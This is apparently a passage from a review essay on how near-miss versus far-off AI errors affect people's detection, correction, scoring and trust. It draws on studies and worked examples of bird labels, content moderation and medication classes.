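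In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and ranked them again. Those who started further from the AI's ranking moved more towards it, even though they judged its advice to be less correct. They also had further to move, and the task had no right answer, so the AI's advice was not an error. Still, these participants shifted towards advice they doubted, whereas the experts in EduPanel often left their own scores unchanged when they disagreed with a score. Asking people only whether advice seems wrong therefore does not show whether they resisted it.

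### When the result could reverse

People who consider close errors less harmful can reasonably argue that the result of the illegal-content study depends on who is using the AI and how it presents its suggestions. Expertise is the most obvious possible factor. Yaniv found that more knowledgeable people gave advice less weight, and in an exploratory analysis by Rahman and colleagues, people with less investment expertise seemed easier to sway. People who rely less on advice should accept fewer close errors, although they could also reject more good recommendations.

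*AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) suggests that knowledge matters most for subtle errors. Students mainly described catching invented citations and false facts, which are easy to look up. The paper argues that flaws in reasoning go unnoticed because finding them takes knowledge of the subject. The evidence is weak, since students can describe only the errors they noticed.

The expertise also has to be in the subject being checked. One biology video in the EduPanel study put DNA copying in the wrong stage of cell division, which is a close error. All 12 experts initially rated the explanation as essentially correct, while the AI caught the mistake. The experts were experienced teachers, but one reported not knowing enough biology to judge.

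None of these studies tested whether experts and beginners differ more on close errors than on distant ones. Sekwenz and colleagues asked participants to rate their own legal knowledge, but used the ratings only to check that the benefit of the second interface was robust. Bondi and colleagues gave their survey to two specialists who worked with the Serengeti photos. Both did better when they knew the AI had been unsure, but two people are too few to support a conclusion about experts.

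Expertise would probably narrow the gap in detection between close and distant errors rather than reverse it. Almost anyone can reject "truck", so an expert who also rejects every "purple finch" detects close errors only as often as distant ones. A reversal is more plausible for correction. Someone who knows finches slightly might remember "house finch" after seeing "purple finch" but not after seeing "truck". The hint would not help a complete beginner, who would not know the name, or a specialist, who would remember it anyway.

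People may also correct close errors more often than distant ones when something else points the errors out. In the cat-and-dog experiment by Harris and colleagues, a coloured border marked every error, and people corrected slightly more of the closer errors than of the more distant ones. The groups differed in other ways, so this is only a hint, but it would make sense if the main disadvantage of close errors is that people don't notice them.

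The illegal-content study's interface with arguments is the closest thing to a test of letting people compare neighbouring options. It removed the disadvantage of near misses but didn't give them a clear advantage. Participants spent longer on their decisions and also saw more information, so the study can't show which helped. More time alone may not be enough, since excluding the fastest respondents in *Critical or Compliant?* made little difference to how many errors people noticed.

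Telling people what to look for might work better than giving them more time. In that study, an AI model found 31% of the missing steps when given a general question about errors, and 79% when the prompt described the possible types of error, with no increase in false alarms. A prompt specifically about missing steps raised detection to 90%, but the model then also flagged half of the sound explanations. The researchers did not test these prompts on people. A birding app could use a similar prompt by showing "Have you ruled out a house finch?" whenever it suggests a purple finch.

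None of these experiments showed people a category hierarchy. An app that suggests a finch could list the other finches beside it, each with a picture, so that users could compare them without having to remember their names. After a close error, the right answer would then be on the screen. If the app instead called the bird a truck, the user would see buses and vans, which would make the mistake even more obvious but wouldn't help identify the bird. With such a display, people could correct more close errors than distant ones, even if they still noticed fewer of the close ones.

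## What close and distant errors do to total scores

People who see a single AI suggestion seem to miss close errors more often than distant ones, but each close error they miss may lower their score less. The combined effect on total scores can depend on how much credit a near answer earns.

### The expected loss per item

There are three ways to end up with a wrong answer when relying on an AI. A person can accept a wrong recommendation, reject a wrong recommendation but choose another wrong answer, or replace a right recommendation with a wrong answer. The expected loss per item is the probability of each outcome multiplied by its cost, added together:

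expected loss = AI error rate × (chance of accepting a wrong recommendation × its cost + chance of rejecting it × chance that the replacement is also wrong × cost of the replacement) + (1 − AI error rate) × chance of replacing a right recommendation with a wrong answer × cost of that answer

In symbols:

L = e × [a × c + (1 − a) × r × d] + (1 − e) × u × s

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| e | The AI's error rate |
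| a | Chance that a person accepts a wrong recommendation |
| c | Cost of accepting it |
| r | Chance that a person who rejects a wrong recommendation chooses another wrong answer |
| d | Cost of that other wrong answer |
| u | Chance that a person replaces a right recommendation with a wrong answer (underreliance) |
| s | Cost of doing so |

If the two AIs are equally accurate, e is the same for both. Close errors usually have a lower c and probably a higher a, but their effect on r, d and u is harder to predict. In tasks with only two possible answers, r is zero, but it can be large when people choose among hundreds of bird species.

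### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, two AIs each label 100 photos and get 20 wrong. One makes close errors, such as "purple finch", and the other makes distant errors, such as "truck". People accept 60% of the close errors and 20% of the distant ones, and they answer everything else correctly.

They therefore accept 12 close errors or 4 distant ones, which gives exact scores of 88 and 96. Now suppose that an accepted close error costs a quarter as much as a distant one, as in the simple graded score for the five-level finch tree:

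- Close errors: 100 − 12 × 0.25 = 97
- Distant errors: 100 − 4 × 1 = 96

The AI with distant errors does better on the exact score and the AI with close errors does better on the graded score, although both scores are computed from the same answers. The two AIs tie when 12 close errors count as much as 4 distant ones, which means each close error counts one third as much as a distant one. If a close error counts less than that, the AI with close errors is better.

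In this simple case, the break-even ratio is the acceptance rate for distant errors divided by the acceptance rate for close ones. The AI's error rate cancels out, so if both AIs made 10 errors instead of 20, the gap between their scores would halve but the ratio would still be one third.

In the illegal-content experiment, people who saw a single suggestion were wrong about three times as often after a near miss as after an out-of-scope error. If all those wrong answers came from accepting the AI's label, a rough estimate of the break-even ratio is a third. The distance scale that Sekwenz and colleagues used scores near misses as 1 and out-of-scope errors as 3, which is also a ratio of a third, so neither kind of error is clearly less harmful on this calculation.

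In the simple graded score, the penalty for a close error relative to a distant one depends on the number of levels in the tree. If someone removed "finch" and "animal" from the finch tree, leaving only species, bird and thing, "purple finch" would be one step away out of a possible two instead of one out of four. Its penalty would rise from a quarter to a half, which is enough to change the winner.

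| Scoring rule | Cost of "purple finch" if "truck" costs 1 | Score with close errors | Score with distant errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit for any bird | 0 | 100 | 96 |
| Graded score, five-level tree | 1/4 | 97 | 96 |
| Break-even | 1/3 | 96 | 96 |
| Graded score, three-level tree | 1/2 | 94 | 96 |
| Exact score | 1 | 88 | 96 |

Exact scoring counts "purple finch" and "truck" as equally bad errors, so it isn't neutral either. Anyone who reports a single total has chosen, intentionally or not, how heavily to count close errors relative to distant ones.

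### Wrong replacements, underreliance and effort

In the example, everyone who rejected a wrong label knew the right one. Suppose instead that half of them choose another wrong label, always a close error, because people who reject "truck" can at least see that the photo shows a finch. Of the 8 people who reject a close error, 4 are still wrong, making 16 wrong answers in all. Of the 16 who reject a distant error, 8 are still wrong, making 12 in all.

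The exact scores are now 84 and 88, so the gap has halved. The break-even ratio rises from a third to a half, because 16 close errors are now weighed against 4 distant errors and 8 close ones. Wrong replacements help the AI with close errors, because its users reject fewer labels and so have fewer chances to choose a different wrong one.

Replacements may be wrong more than half the time. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), people saw the AI's two most likely answers to hard questions, each with a short explanation. When the AI was wrong, people adopted its suggestion 61.0% of the time. Of those who rejected it, 28.9% found the right answer, so r was about 71%. At that rate, the 8-point gap in the worked example would shrink to about 2 points, and the break-even ratio would rise to about 0.63.

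That figure comes from the questions the AI was least confident about. Some were from exams meant for experts, and the participants were not experts. On easier questions, more of the people who rejected a wrong suggestion would presumably know the right answer.

The chance of a wrong replacement may also differ between close and distant errors. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues read through individual questions and found 18 that most people answered correctly even though neither suggestion was right. In many of these, at least one suggestion was close to the right answer, and they thought this had made the suggestion easy to check and correct. This is weak evidence that a close error narrows the search, because they did not measure how close the suggestions were or report how often people accepted the close ones.

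Underreliance can cancel the advantage of the AI with distant errors. In the original example, that AI is 8 points ahead on the exact score. The lead would disappear if its users also replaced 8 of the 80 right recommendations with wrong answers and users of the other AI replaced none. Those 8 wrong answers would also lower its graded score, making distant errors look even worse.

The formula leaves out the effort of correcting an error, which matters to an organisation that pays people by the hour. *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024) compares two AIs that help people draw boxes around objects in video. The "zealous" AI misses fewer objects but draws more unnecessary boxes, and the "restrained" AI does the reverse. Deleting an unnecessary box is easier than adding a missing one, so the paper recommends the zealous AI, but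 it notes that the restrained AI could be right for a task in which unnecessary boxes are harder to correct.

In the worked example, people correct 8 close errors or 16 distant ones. If every correction took the same effort, including that effort in the total score would favour the AI with close errors. It would reverse the exact ranking only if correcting an error counted as heavily as leaving it in place. Close errors may also take more effort to rule out than distant ones, which would reduce this advantage.

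Improving the AI doesn't guarantee a better total either, because people may check a more accurate AI less carefully. If its error rate fell from 20% to 15% but people then accepted 85% of its close errors instead of 60%, they would accept 12.75 errors per 100 items instead of 12. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model of yes-or-no decisions, in which a person weights their own evidence and the AI's and adds the two together.

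Someone who weighed the evidence perfectly would do at least as well as either the person or the AI alone, but someone who weighs it badly can do worse with a more capable AI. According to the paper, the result depends partly on how much the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's. For example, if a birdwatcher and an AI both rely on a finch's reddish colour, they share one piece of evidence, which the birdwatcher may count twice.

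### What an unchanged total can hide

Two groups with the same total score may have caught very different numbers of errors. Schoeffer and colleagues show how wide the range is for tasks with two possible answers. If an AI is 70% accurate, people who accept all its recommendations catch no errors and score 70%. People who accept only 40% of them can also score 70% if, out of every 100 recommendations, they reject all 30 wrong ones and 30 right ones.

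*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a large study of AI oversight, found a less extreme version of this. Sampura Research led the work, with one author from Stanford University and one from the UK AI Security Institute. The study collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous or whether an AI had lied. Three people answered each question, and the most common answer counted as the group's.

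Some people worked without help. Others saw up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, each with a short reason, in random order and without confidence figures. The total score was nearly the same, at 62.5% without help and 61.7% with it. But the share of right answers fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, and rose by 7.3 percentage points on those it got right.

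Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions, so the two changes nearly cancel:

- Questions Sonnet got wrong: 34.7% × −16.1 points = −5.6 points
- Questions Sonnet got right: 65.3% × 7.3 points = +4.8 points

The sum is −0.8 points, which matches the change in the total. People corrected far fewer of the AI's errors, but someone who looked only at the total would conclude that the suggestions made almost no difference.

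A different kind of help had a similar effect. Google's Gemini model split each question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to people. The total score rose to 64.5%, but the share of right answers on questions that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. People often had little left to do. In a set of questions about different cultures, for example, Gemini had already answered 96% of the smaller questions.

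Showing people the right answer did not always help. In two of the eight sets of questions, Shi and colleagues examined cases where Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right. Among people who chose one of the suggestions, only 11% picked the right one in the first set and 16% in the second. Showing the answers near a close error may therefore be less useful than it sounds, unless people have some way to tell them apart.

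The drop in correction is large, but the suggestions may not have caused all of it. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and could not establish that they had assigned people at random. They also judged whether the AI got a question wrong by the answer it gave when working alone, which could differ from the suggestions people saw. For two sets of factual questions, the AI could search the web when it worked alone but not when it helped people. On one of these sets, the suggestions lowered people's accuracy by 26.3 points, perhaps partly because the suggestions were poor.

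Small differences between totals can also come from the grading. The program that read people's answers to the culture questions at first discarded 25.8% of answers from people without help, mostly because of how they had typed them, but only 0.08% from people with Gemini's help. Shi and colleagues found that this gap accounted for most of Gemini's apparent benefit on these questions, and they corrected it before reporting the results.

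In the study by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, the total score rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3% with the two suggestions. The comparison covered 122 questions, 46 of which the AI had answered correctly by itself.

| Questions | Right answers without help | Right answers with two suggestions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (46) | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points (p = .006) |
| AI wrong (76) | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points (p = .213) |

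About two thirds of the improvement came from the questions the AI got right, although these were only 38% of all the questions. There is no sign here that help made people worse at correcting errors, as it seemed to in the study by Shi and colleagues. But the higher total score is not good evidence that help made them better at it either, because the gain on the questions the AI got wrong could be due to chance.

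The 61% of people who adopted a wrong suggestion still gave the right answer 22% of the time, presumably because some of them chose the AI's second suggestion, which was right. The 61% is therefore not quite the same as the share of people who would accept a single wrong label.

A third study, *AI assisted teams outperform AI led teams but not human only team* (2026), reports on teams that tried to reproduce published research. AI assistance did not change most outcomes, but teams that used it detected fewer major errors. These errors were in the research rather than in the AI's recommendations, so the result concerns how vigilant the teams were in general.

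None of the three studies varied hierarchical distance, so they do not show whether close or distant errors lead to better total scores. But they show why equal totals for the two AIs would not be enough to determine whether close errors are less harmful.

People who are good at detecting AI errors may also not score higher if they don't act on what they detect, like the teaching experts in the study by Dong and colleagues, who seldom revised their ratings.

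### When a near answer deserves credit

Whether graded scoring is fair depends on how the label is used. Suppose an archive sorts old photographs into folders for birds, mammals and vehicles. A house finch labelled "purple finch" still goes into the bird folder, while one labelled "truck" goes into the wrong folder and may be lost. Exact scoring would be too harsh here, because it penalises the first mistake even though it doesn't affect the sorting. Even the simple graded score would be too strict, because it still takes off a quarter of a point.

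The same reasoning applies to a statistical office that publishes figures only for broad groups. If it reports a total for group A02, mistaking code A022 for A021 doesn't change that total. But the same mistake makes two figures wrong if the office later publishes one for each code.

When the label decides which drug a patient receives, by contrast, near answers should get no credit for being near. Morphine and hydromorphone are both opioids and are close together in the standard tree of medication classes, but hydromorphone is several times as strong. A patient who gets it at a dose meant for morphine could stop breathing. As with the death cap, a graded score based on the tree would give this dangerous mistake most of the credit.

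Exact scoring can be too lenient in such a case, because it penalizes hydromorphone no more than a harmless vitamin from a distant branch of the tree. If people are also more likely to notice the vitamin, the close error is both more harmful and less likely to be caught. A hospital should estimate the harm from each confusion directly, and penalize some close errors more than distant ones. But a hospital that only wants to count patients taking opioids could reasonably give full credit for either name. The fair score depends on how the hospital uses the label.

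Confusing house finches with purple finches does no harm in a bird survey that counts all finches together. But if the survey is meant to detect a decline in purple finches, an AI that keeps labelling house finches as purple finches could hide the decline. Labelling the house finches as trucks would do less damage to the purple finch count, because those mistakes would be easy to find and remove.

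Researchers often don't know how other people will use their labels, so it helps to report more than one score. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* does this for 600 people who each labelled 16 images, some of them deliberately blurred or covered with artificial snow or frost. It reports both accuracy and the length of the path between the chosen label and the right one in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. The path length measures how far off an answer was, but not how much harm the mistake would do.

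Reporting the break-even ratio as well would let readers compare it with how harmful a close error is, relative to a distant one, in their own setting. That relative harm might be near zero for an archive and one or more for a pharmacy. The break-even ratio should come with a range, since it depends on acceptance rates that experiments estimate imprecisely. In the worked example, if the true acceptance rate for distant errors were anywhere from 10% to 30%, the break-even ratio could be between one sixth and one half. The quarter-point penalty for "purple finch" falls inside that range, so the one-point lead of the AI with close errors would not be enough reason to choose it.

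## How close and distant errors change trust and later reliance

An error can also do harm later, because it affects how people treat the AI's next recommendation. Distant errors could cause underreliance. For example, someone who sees an app label a house finch "truck" may doubt the app when it names the next bird correctly. Close errors could leave trust too high, because someone who doesn't notice the app mislabelling three house finches in a row as "purple finch" may check the fourth label even less carefully.

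A drop in trust can be useful if people trusted the AI too much before, but many people already reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the general public with participants from West Point, the US military academy. Both groups failed to follow about 45% of an AI's correct advice, and they made this mistake more often than they followed incorrect advice.

Researchers measure trust by asking people to rate an AI, asking what they would pay to use it, or recording whether they accept its advice. The results can differ, since a person can rate an AI poorly and still follow its advice. The errors also differ from study to study, usually in how hard the item was, how plausible the mistake looked or how serious its consequences would be. Researchers have rarely studied hierarchical distance. Harris and colleagues came closest to varying it in their cat-and-dog experiment,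 and found no clear difference in people's willingness to rely on the model.

### How accurate the AI seems

Papenmeier and colleagues tested whether equally accurate classifiers seem equally accurate to people. Each classifier labeled sentences by whether they described a laptop or a jacket that the writer wanted to buy. A sentence that mentions pockets and a hood is easy to classify, while one about buying "a new cheap one" could describe either product. In a preliminary test, everyone classified the easy sentences correctly, compared with 70% to 80% of people for the difficult sentences and about half for the ones the researchers called impossible.

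In the main experiment, 45 people saw each classifier's labels for the same 30 sentences, ten of each kind. Each classifier got eight labels wrong (73% accuracy), all on one kind of sentence. Participants said whether they agreed with each label, received no feedback, and then estimated how many labels were right.

| Sentences with the eight errors | Agreement with the ten labels of that kind | Estimated accuracy | Rating, from 1 to 7 |
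|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 21% | 66% | 5.29 |
| Difficult | 58% | 73% | 5.49 |
| Impossible | 67% | 78% | 5.87 |

Only two of the ten labels in each row were right, so someone who judged them all correctly would agree with 20% of them. People caught nearly all the errors on easy sentences and underestimated that classifier's accuracy by 7 percentage points. They missed many of the errors on impossible sentences and overestimated that classifier's accuracy by 5 points. This fits both predictions about trust, if close errors resemble mistakes on hard items and distant errors resemble mistakes on easy ones. But there were only two possible labels, so every error was equally distant from the right answer.

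People who missed errors were still not fully confident in the classifier. Those whose classifier failed on impossible sentences agreed with 86% of its labels overall but thought only 78% were right. Several participants said they had agreed when in doubt. Hard sentences lowered people's opinion even of a classifier that made no mistakes. People estimated its accuracy at 82% on the mixed set of sentences and 95% on a set of easy ones.

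A beginner who knows that finches are hard to tell apart may likewise accept "purple finch" but still have some doubt about the app. One who doesn't know this has no reason to doubt it. Papenmeier and colleagues did not test whether participants' estimates affected how much they would rely on the classifier later.

### Answers far from what people expect

Heuer and Breiter interviewed people with a background in machine learning about systems that recognise objects in pictures. The interviewees considered an error less severe if the wrong label was semantically plausible, which usually means related to the right one. However, opinions given in an interview may not match what people do with a recommendation.

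The other study is a field experiment in *Human Learning about AI*, in which parents asked an AI questions about childcare. According to the podcast Colloquy, 95% of the AI's answers were helpful. The researchers compared people's reactions to answers that were equally uninformative but differed in how closely they resembled the answer a person would expect. The less similar answers reduced trust significantly.

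For example, a parent who asks about a baby's sleep might forgive an unhelpful answer about naps more easily than an equally unhelpful one about car seats. This is good evidence that distance can affect trust separately from usefulness. However, similarity to an expected answer differs from hierarchical distance, and an unhelpful answer can lower a parent's trust only if they notice that it is unhelpful.

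### How severe people think AI errors are

*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites earlier findings that people often expect algorithms to be almost perfect, and lose trust in them quickly after an error, whatever its severity. If people consider all AI errors equally bad, a close error would preserve trust only if they didn't notice it.

*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) found that severity matters, at least in some settings. Its 364 participants played either a military operator looking for security risks or a social media moderator protecting children from harmful images. Each saw an AI classify 14 images. For most participants, the AI made one mistake, raising a false alarm on the first image, the last or one in between. A separate group of 117 people had judged which false alarms were severe.

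Participants then rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5. Trust averaged 3.03 in the severe conditions and 3.27 in the mild ones (p = .039). One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild error came last.

Timing probably mattered because people remember recent events better and because, after an error on the last image, there are no more correct answers to restore trust. Some participants who saw an early error said their opinion improved as the AI got the other images right. If distant errors came late in an experiment, they could therefore seem to reduce trust more than they do.

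The clear differences between individual conditions were all in the military setting. There, trust was 0.91 points lower after a severe final error than after a mild one. People who saw a mild final error trusted the AI about as much as those who saw no error. A single mild error may therefore barely reduce trust even if people notice it, though a series of them could have a different effect. Severity here meant how bad people thought the false alarm was, which need not match its distance from the right answer in a hierarchy.

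Müller's train study, *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, compares plausible mistakes with implausible ones. In the first of its three experiments, 33 people watched 48 short image sequences in which a simulated AI marked the people it had detected near railway tracks. They rated its performance from 0 to 100:

| What the AI did | Rating of the whole sequence | Average rating of the single images |
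|---|---|---|
| Marked everyone | 95.0 | 95.4 |
| Missed someone who was hard to see | 66.2 | 74.5 |
| Missed someone in plain sight | 53.9 | 69.0 |

Most of the loss, about 29 points, came from the AI making any error at all, so even a plausible error does considerable harm once people notice it. The gap between plausible and absurd errors was more than twice as large for whole sequences as for single images. People may hold an absurd error against an AI more strongly when they judge it overall.

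The AI lost a further 12 points for missing someone in plain sight, but this drop doesn't reflect plausibility alone, because those people tended to be closer to the train. Danger influenced the ratings most, although Müller had told participants that the AI could not assess danger. Participants rated plausible misses at 36.3 points on average if the person was on the tracks just ahead of the train, but at 81.9 if the person was far away and off the tracks. For people on the tracks just ahead, participants even rated implausible misses higher (44.9) than plausible ones.

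A second railway study suggests that people care most about whether an AI gets the important feature right. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, asked 33 people to rate a simulated AI that classified scenes as dangerous or not. To explain each decision, the AI showed five small pictures of what it had supposedly recognised. These are the possible explanations for a scene with someone walking on the tracks, along with the average ratings over all scenes:

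| Explanation | What the five pictures showed | Rating, from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| Generalisation | People doing various things on tracks | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | People standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| Wrong relation to the tracks | People walking in various places | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | People in similar clothes | 31.9 |

The generalisation is like calling a house finch a "finch", which is broad but correct, and the wrong action is like calling it a "purple finch". Müller expected people to rate generalisations as highly as precise explanations and above wrong actions. Instead, people rated them below precise explanations and about the same as wrong actions. People may therefore give an AI little credit for using a broader label when it is unsure.

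Ratings dropped much further when the pictures lost the connection to the tracks, the reason walking is dangerous. But ratings depended even more on whether participants agreed with the AI's decision than on its explanation. Precise explanations scored about 87 to 91 when participants agreed and only 33 to 41 when they disagreed. In both railway studies, people judged an AI's performance without having to use its advice.

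People's ratings of how severe an error is may also not predict well whether they would use an AI again. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, people rated factual errors, biased answers and hallucinations (content the AI had made up) as about equally severe, but they were more willing to reuse the chatbot after a factual error than after a biased answer or a hallucination.

### What people pay to use the AI again

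Bids with real money are closer to behaviour than ratings are. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed 577 people an AI's attempts to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The AI failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. The researchers expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complex ones.

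Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the drawn price and used the AI. Under this rule, participants do best by bidding what they think the chance is worth, so someone who expects the AI to succeed half the time should bid about 25 cents.

The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. It was 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .161). Based on the rounded figures, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from roughly −1 to +3 cents. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but errors on simple diagrams could still lower the average bid by up to about 3 cents more than errors on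 complex ones, about half the drop from one error to five.

People did report lower general expectations of how useful AI would be to them after errors on simple diagrams than after errors on complex ones (p = .036). In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI also bid less after five errors on simple diagrams than after five on complex ones. New users may therefore react more strongly to absurd mistakes, but this needs a separate test.

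Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an AI with strange weaknesses if they can see where those weaknesses are. In their experiment, the errors were all at one end of the difficulty scale, so people could easily learn where the AI made errors. If "truck" errors seem to come at random, they could damage trust more.

Participants also saw a summary of the AI's record, which included any errors they had missed on complex diagrams. In the study by Papenmeier and colleagues, errors on hard sentences could go uncounted. If close errors preserve trust mainly because people don't notice them, feedback should remove much of that advantage.

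### Whether people follow opposing advice

In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi directly measured people's acceptance of machine advice. They used three tasks: predicting whether a speed dater wanted to see someone again, predicting whether a defendant would commit another crime, and judging whether a person in a photo was over 21. First, 305 people answered without help, which showed the cases people find hard.

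The researchers then created decision aids by changing some correct answers to wrong ones. One kind of aid made human-like errors, on the cases that most people got wrong. Another made complementary errors, on the cases that people found easiest. A third made random errors. For each task, they made versions that were as accurate as a majority vote of people (60% to 76%) and versions that were 84% accurate, so they could compare types of error at equal accuracy.

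Another 596 people each used one aid for 50 cases, answering before and after they saw its advice. They learned the right answer after each of the first 25 cases. For the other 25, they got no feedback but earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

| | Human-like errors | Complementary errors |
|---|---|---|
| Advice contradicted the first answer | 26% of decisions | 57% of decisions |
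| People switched when the advice contradicted them | 43% | 26% |
| Switches to the aid's answer | 11% of all decisions | 15% of all decisions |

People were more willing to follow opposing advice from the aids with human-like errors than from those with complementary errors. They also rated the aids with human-like errors as more useful and predictable, and thought they were about 6 percentage points more accurate. Yet people changed more answers overall when using the aids with complementary errors.

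The study's regression estimates that when an aid with human-like errors contradicted people, they switched to its answer about 47% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. With complementary errors, the figures were about 36% and 12%. People were thus less likely to follow the complementary aids, especially when the advice was wrong. This pattern is consistent with distant errors reducing trust and close errors keeping it high.

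Besides trust, case difficulty could explain the result, because the aids contradicted people on different cases. When an aid with human-like errors gave correct advice, it was usually on a case that most people got right, so someone who had made a mistake could easily recognise the correction. Correct advice from a complementary aid was often about the hardest cases, where people may have had no way to tell that it was correct. The regression adjusts for differences between cases, but it can't fully separate their effect from that of the aid.

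People preferred the aids with human-like errors, but the complementary aids raised their accuracy slightly more, a difference that was only just significant (p < .05). The complementary aids could help where people needed it most, while the other aids were wrong on those cases. But people used less of the complementary aids' potential. When either their first answer or the advice was right, they ended with a right answer less often with the complementary aids than with the others.

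These tasks had only two possible answers, so wrong answers could not differ in how close they were to the truth. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest using tasks with more than two possible answers to compare aids that make different mistakes on the same item, which could include comparing close and distant errors. To isolate the effect on later trust, all participants would then need to receive the same further advice. The diagram study came close to this design, but it measured bids instead of acceptance.

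### A trade-off between trust and help

Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, turn this conflict into a mathematical model. In the model, people keep their own answer whenever they feel confident. When they are unsure, they sometimes follow the AI, and how often depends on how much it has contradicted them where they felt sure:

chance of following the AI when unsure = 1 − share of confident answers that the AI contradicts

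accuracy when unsure = chance of following the AI × AI's accuracy + (1 − chance of following the AI) × person's own accuracy

Suppose a birdwatcher confidently recognises common birds but correctly names only half of the difficult ones. The table applies the two formulas to three imaginary AIs.

| AI | Contradicts her confident answers | AI's accuracy on difficult birds | Her accuracy on difficult birds with its help |
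|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 5% | 60% | 0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 50% = 59.5% |
| Helpful | 30% | 90% | 0.70 × 90% + 0.30 × 50% = 78% |
| Often absurd | 80% | 90% | 0.20 × 90% + 0.80 × 50% = 58% |

The helpful AI loses some of the birdwatcher's trust, but its help outweighs that loss. The third AI identifies difficult birds just as well, but it makes so many mistakes on common ones that she mostly ignores it. She does slightly worse with it than with the agreeable AI, which has much less knowledge of birds.

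Amin and colleagues propose two models, one trained to agree with people where they are confident and one trained to be right where they are unsure. A routing rule determines which model's advice people see. In a test built from data on people's accuracy and confidence, this raised the accuracy of final decisions by up to 9% compared with a standard AI. The test simulated how people would rely on the advice, so real users may respond differently.

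The model includes how often the AI contradicts someone but not how far apart the two answers are. If the birdwatcher is sure that she sees a house finch, "purple finch" and "truck" reduce her trust by the same amount. The parenting experiment suggests that "truck" would reduce it more. If so, the model understates how much trust an AI could keep by making errors that are close to the right answer.
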